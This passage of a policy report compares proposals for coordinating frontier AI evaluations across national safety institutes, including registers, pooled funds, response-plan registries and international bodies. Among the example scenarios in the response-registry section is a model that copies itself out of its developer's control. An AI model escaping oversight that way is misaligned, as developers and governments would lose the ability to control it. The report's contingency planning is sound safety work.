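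Another institute would add most by building a different network with people defending it, which would check the British finding and cover the unfinished part of the April plan. UK AISI's more immediate problem is that two models have now solved Zero Energy every time they finished a run, so the success rate can no longer distinguish between them or show whether the next model is better. Only time and cost can still do that. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, nearly three times as long and about two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

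## Proposals for dividing the work

Every institute would benefit from a second hacking test with people defending the network, but nobody has the job of deciding which institute should build it. Since 2024, researchers, company heads and governments have proposed ways to settle such questions. Some proposals would help evaluators divide the work among themselves, and others would put one body in charge. They compare as follows:

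| Proposal | Would it reveal an untested area? | Would it survive one member's withdrawal? | Does it need powers that nobody has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation by risk or region | Only if members start from a full list of subjects | Only with a second tester for each subject | No |
| A lead for each subject | Within a subject, but not between subjects | Yes, apart from the subject affected | No, if leads only convene |
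| A rotating lead | Depends on who holds the post | Yes | No |
| A register of tests | Yes, if someone compares it with a list of risks | Yes, with less information | No, if filing is voluntary |
| Sorting tests by who should build them | No | Yes, if several bodies can build each test | No, though some options need new laws |
| A permanent secretariat | Yes, if it keeps a register | Yes, unless the host or main funder leaves | No |
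| A pooled fund | Yes, and it could pay for the missing test | Yes, with less money | No, but developers still control access |
| Exchange of response plans | It reveals missing responses, not missing tests | Yes, with less information | No, if filing is voluntary |
| An international inspection agency | Yes | Not if the United States leaves | Yes |
| An international body that certifies countries | It reveals missing rules, not missing tests | Probably | No |
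| A national body as lead | Yes | Not if that country stops cooperating | Yes, over other countries' institutes |

### Specialisation by risk or region

*Safer together* suggests that each institute concentrate on what it does best or worries about most. One might work on incident response and another on technical tests. If they shared their findings, they would compete less for the few people with the right skills. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) gives the example of one institute studying how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour while another tests whether models help people with dangerous biology. Belfield expects this division to be more efficient than every institute spending a little on everything.

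Neither proposal includes a procedure for dividing the work. The members would need to agree on a list of subjects, choose from it in turn, and share results in enough detail for the others to rely on them. The list matters most because without it, several institutes would probably choose hacking, and nobody would notice if a subject had been left out.

A division by region, which *AI Safety Institutes* also raised in 2024, suits language testing better than cybersecurity testing. An institute in Nairobi is well placed to find a model's faults in Kiswahili, but a model that can break into a company network in Ottawa can do the same in Tokyo.

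The main danger of dividing the work is that a partner may stop cooperating. If Britain had specialised in hacking evaluations and left biology to the Americans, it would have had no biology team to fall back on when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI in September 2026. Even with a team, it would have lacked the newest models.

The institutes could guard against losing expertise by giving each subject a backup team. With ten institutes and ten subjects, each institute could spend 80% of its effort on the subject it leads and 20% on backing up another institute's subject. Every subject would then still have a tester if one institute left.

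Britain has begun seeking partners besides the United States. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In October, Britain and Canada agreed to exchange evaluation methods regularly and to explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges. They also plan to pass sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, part of their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Great Britain*). Such partners could keep British expertise from depending on the US government, but they could not supply American models.

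### Subject leads and rotating leads

One model for subject leads is American policy on critical infrastructure, which gives each sector a lead government agency. The agency brings the sector's owners and operators together through standing channels for sharing information. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) presents these agencies as one of several mechanisms that AI governance could adapt, though mainly for handling crises.

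For evaluation, the members might choose one institute to lead on hacking and another to lead on fraud by AI agents. Each lead would collect the others' plans, point out what was missing and ask for volunteers. The strand leaders in the joint exercises did similar work for a few months at a time. A permanent hacking lead would probably have noticed that no institute was testing networks with live defenders, and could have asked for help before UK AISI spent five months on a network without defenders.

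However, a subject without a lead could be neglected. Some risks also span several subjects. Mengesha gives the example of a cyberattack that disables the safety procedures in a biological laboratory, which a hacking lead and a biology lead might each leave to the other. The members could reduce this problem by having the leads meet regularly and by giving one of them responsibility for risks that fit nowhere else.

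A rotating lead would cover every subject, but only for a limited term. *Safer together* models this arrangement on the G7, with each member running the Network in turn. No country could dominate for long, and each host could bring its own expertise. But each new host could change the agenda, and the Network could lose knowledge at every handover. For example, Singapore might spend a year trying to fill a gap that the next host has no interest in. If a host withdrew, the next member could take over early, but this would work well only if the departing host had left good records.

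### A shared register of tests

The closest existing proposal to a register of tests is *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford research memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues. It suggests that governments could require developers to register their internal safety tests in advance and report on the tests they develop. Public bodies would receive fuller reports than the public, and could see which tests existed and which were missing.

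Institutes and private evaluators could use the same idea among themselves:

1. Before starting work, an evaluator enters the subject, the type of model, the language, the stage of use and the expected dates.
2. Someone compares the entries with a list of risks and circulates the gaps.
3. Evaluators that have chosen the same test decide whether one of them should change method or subject.
4. Each evaluator records whether it finished the test, what access it had and what it left out.

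The last step matters because published results don't reliably show what work is unfinished. An entry marking UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra as an agent "not completed" would have let other evaluators see which tests a second team could help with.

The obvious objection is that an entry in the register could reveal what a government fears, or that a developer is about to release a model. But an entry can name a subject and a month without including the questions or the model's name, and the members could restrict the more sensitive entries to governments. That restriction would make the register less useful to private evaluators, who might still duplicate the work listed in those entries.

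An evaluator could also claim a subject and then do nothing, which would discourage others from testing it. To prevent this, entries could expire if work had not begun by an agreed date. The institutes could start such a register without any new law, but making every developer take part would require legislation in most countries.

### Who should build each test

Thurnherr and colleagues also ask who should develop a test in the first place, which is a separate question from who should run it. A biology institute could write a test that a developer then runs on its own model. They describe four options:

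| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| An institute alone | Independence, good security, access to secret information | Expensive; does little to help private evaluators grow |
| An institute with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, with secret information still available | Expensive, and takes time to coordinate |
| A third party with a grant | Room for experiments and replication | Less public oversight and quality control |
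| The developer | Expertise, model access and lower cost | Conflict of interest and less oversight |

The paper lists eight criteria for choosing between these options, although it gives the total as nine. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs secret information, how urgent the test is, and whether the body building it has a strong reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it requires, and how easily a government could check that the finished test works.

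Decision-makers would first rule out anyone who lacks the skills, money, access or security clearance to build the test. They would then ask which of the remaining candidates could build a good test fastest, and which were independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. If a capable candidate had a conflict of interest, they would also ask whether a public body could detect a faulty test and how long that would take.

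Thurnherr and colleagues assign different biology tests to different bodies. Building a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require secret information and deep access to the model, so they give that work to institutes and other public bodies. An evaluator could test whether a model helps a novice use information that is already public by comparing people who have the model's help with people who do not. That takes expertise in biology but little model access and probably no secret information. For this kind of test, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend funding several third parties, and possibly requiring developers to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

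The sorting process starts with a test that someone has already thought of, so it cannot find neglected risks. The criteria can also conflict. For example, a developer may be able to build an urgent hacking test fastest but also have the most to gain from making it easy. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not detailed enough to settle every case.

They worry that institutes could become a "single point of failure" if governments cut the institutes' budgets, which is one reason they favour a wider market of evaluators. They suggest that institutes accredit private evaluators and negotiate with developers for access on the evaluators' behalf. An evaluator backed by an institute could bargain harder, although institutes can lose access too, as UK AISI did in September.

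They also suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could build and run the most critical tests for everyone else. This would put the work where access is easiest, but it would make the other countries more dependent on the United States. Those countries could reduce the danger by keeping a few staff who can check the American test records.

### A permanent secretariat

*Safer together* considers two kinds of permanent secretariat, besides the rotating one, to run the Network's joint business. A secretariat in one country, like the World Bank's in Washington, would be stable and could use the host's existing contacts, but other members might suspect the host of favouring itself. One inside the UN or the OECD would look more neutral and could collect contributions based on each country's GDP. But it might be slow, and might lose its focus on the most advanced models as it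 tried to satisfy a wider membership.

Belfield proposed a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits. The secretariat would still work under each summit's host government. Between summits, it would keep discussions going and check whether companies were honouring their safety commitments.

A secretariat could best help divide the work by keeping the register and regularly publishing a list of gaps. Nobody would have to follow its advice, but a minister could at least ask why a serious gap had stayed on the list for two years. A small office could do this without taking many specialists away from testing. The safest host would be a country or organisation whose work could continue if Washington left. The members would also need to agree in advance who would take over if the host withdrew.

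### A pooled fund for outside assessment

Many gaps persist because no one will pay to fill them, and developers choose many of the evaluators they pay. In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published Koivula and Tlaie's proposal for a common fund meant to solve both problems.

Each leading developer would pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. The proposed share is 0.05%, which at the time would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, comparable to what a large American company pays its financial auditor. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the initial money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid breaking competition law.

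The fund, rather than the developer, would choose and pay each assessor. It would set minimum standards for experience and security, approve methods, and rotate assessors who had worked with one company for too long. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, from which it also earned millions in consulting fees.

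If five developers paid $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, the fund would have $150 million a year, or 15 times CAISI's budget for 2026. The fund could use some of the money to test neglected languages or risks that no developer would choose to pay for. If the largest contributor left, the fund would lose a third of its income but could keep working.

The fund would not guarantee assessors access to models, however. A developer could pay its full share and still give the fund's assessor only three days with a model, refuse a particular assessor, or threaten to leave after a damaging report. AEF-1, the private evaluators' standard, describes the access that assessors need but cannot make a developer grant it. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments, and that stronger liability laws will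 give developers another reason to take part. Until then, the fund would work best if developers signed multi-year contracts covering both access and payment.

### Exchanging response plans in advance

A test result is of limited use if nobody knows how the others will respond to it. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies explain what they will do to prevent a disaster but leave them unprepared to coordinate if prevention fails. The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

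1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
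4. The participants hold exercises, then use the lessons from these and from real incidents to update the scenarios.

Such an exchange could have helped during the events of September 2026. Suppose one scenario had been a new model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The American plan might have been for US agencies to test the model first and ask developers to keep it from foreign evaluators for two weeks, while the British plan might have relied on access from the first day. The authority would have seen the conflict, and the two governments could have negotiated a time limit before either needed the model.

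#### Why nobody pays for it

Mengesha thinks organisations spend too little on this kind of preparation because each bears the full cost of its own work while all share the benefit. Suppose writing a plan costs an organisation 3 units and gives each of ten organisations, including the writer, 1 unit of benefit. The plan is worth 10 units in total, but its writer spends 3 to gain 1. If all ten write plans, each receives 10 units and spends 3, for a net gain of 7. An organisation that writes no plan while the other nine do gains 9 units and spends nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

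The same incentive applies to registers and secretariats. Response plans have further drawbacks for the organisations that write them. A company that commits to a response gives up some freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. It also has to choose its triggers carefully, since false alarms damage its credibility and missed warnings allow harm to grow, and it has to keep the plan up to date.

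Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players stopped investing in a common defence when they did not know how close they were to disaster. If AI developers exchanged plans, each would know more about what the others intended to do, though they still would not know where the danger begins.

#### Objections and replies

A government could file a plan and ignore it in a crisis. Mengesha suggests giving organisations with good plans easier access to public computing power and government contracts, and having participants post bonds they would forfeit if they failed to act. These incentives could work on companies but would have little effect on the White House. Mengesha replies that starting with an imperfect system is better than waiting for a perfect one, and that even voluntary plans reduce uncertainty among those who file them.

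Another objection is that a registry without every important participant would be irrelevant. Mengesha expects successful systems to start with one country, a pair of governments or a group of developers and grow as trust increases. Mengesha also acknowledges that participants might mistake a filed plan for real preparation. Exercises would help, because an organisation that cannot carry out its plan in a drill is unlikely to manage it in an emergency.

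### An international body in charge

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories included leaders from five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore.

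The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement does not create an agency, set the thresholds or bind anyone. Any UN institution might also have a rival in China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which had 28 other founding countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*.

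The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also promised not to stifle an industry he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to brief the Security Council a day later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already called for independent evaluators to have complete access to the leading developers.

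#### An inspection agency

Belfield's five-phase plan would eventually produce an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards and inspects facilities. First, the institutes test a generation of models. Second, they build systems for sharing data and running joint tests. Third, governments use the AI summits to agree on common safeguards. Fourth, they begin to monitor compliance by comparing companies' claims with independent findings. Fifth, they try out audits and inspections of data centres.

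By December 2026 the institutes had tested several generations of models and run joint exercises, but governments had not reached the later phases. Belfield proposes encouraging governments to join by making access to advanced chips depend on compliance.

Critics of the nuclear comparison make three main arguments, and Belfield answers each:

- **Governments do not agree on the danger.** Belfield replies that they agreed more than critics supposed, and that evaluations would supply further evidence. That reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now that the US President has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax".
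- **Software is harder to control than uranium.** Belfield points out that training an advanced model takes enormous data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors can find. This would be less true if developers learned to train such models with much less computing power, or across many small sites, as Belfield accepts.
- **The IAEA has failed.** Belfield says most assessments find that it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations.

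An agency with inspectors could find untested areas and order someone to examine them, but only if governments gave it that power. If the United States stayed out, the agency would have no authority over the developers of the strongest closed models.

#### A body that certifies countries

Robert Trager, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, proposes an international body that would not need inspectors. Trager, who also co-wrote the Oxford memo, models it on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The task force checks whether countries have adequate laws against money laundering and lists those that do not. Banks often avoid countries on its blacklist, so governments have a strong reason to comply. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

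Similarly, a group of governments would found the AI version by declaration and adopt standards, which might require every country to make its developers accept outside evaluations. The body would certify countries that met the standards, and members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips from uncertified countries, and South Korea could withhold memory. Trager thinks that governments could set up the body within months, and that Washington and Beijing would probably join if their trading partners did.

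The plan's main advantage over an inspection agency is that governments already have the trade powers it needs. It might also survive without the United States, because American companies depend on foreign suppliers, although those suppliers also depend on American customers and the US government could retaliate. Each country would organise its own testing, so ten certified countries could all test for hacking and neglect the same risks. To prevent this, the members would have to add a register or a division of subjects to the standards.

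Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 governments, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon wants the board to evaluate models before release. It would need testers and access to unreleased models, which a body that only makes recommendations would not have. Governments had not launched the board when Solomon described it on 22 September.

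Governments can set up new institutions quickly. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* gives the example of the International Energy Agency, created soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But those governments wanted a common response, and the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, has rejected one for AI.

### A national body in charge

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that a new American body take the lead. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, it would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. Developers would fund the new body, which would examine advanced models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

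Such a body could get American models more easily than any foreign institute could. If it published a list of what it had tested, other evaluators could look for what it had missed. But a developer could refuse to take part unless Congress made the body's examinations compulsory, and developers who funded it could gain influence over its standards. Government oversight is the usual answer to that influence. Other countries would depend on an American body that a future administration could tell to stop sharing its results.

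Britain is the other main candidate. In 2024, Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* predicted that the British institute would keep leading the Network because of its early start, funding and skilled staff. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN on 22 September 2026 that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during its G20 presidency in 2027. British officials had told AI leaders that they expected "full and total visibility" of new models, according to Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*.

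Business Standard reports that Burnham spent the week in New York promoting a leading role for UK AISI. News of the White House's request to developers broke that same week. Britain could lead the drafting of standards without access to the newest American models, but it could not promise other countries that it would test those models.

In December, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain and India could lead the way towards a shared understanding of technical standards, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. This would bring in a large country from outside the Network, and common standards would make it easier for governments to recognise each other's tests. But the standards would not specify who tests what, so Britain would still need to persuade the other institutes to divide the subjects between them.
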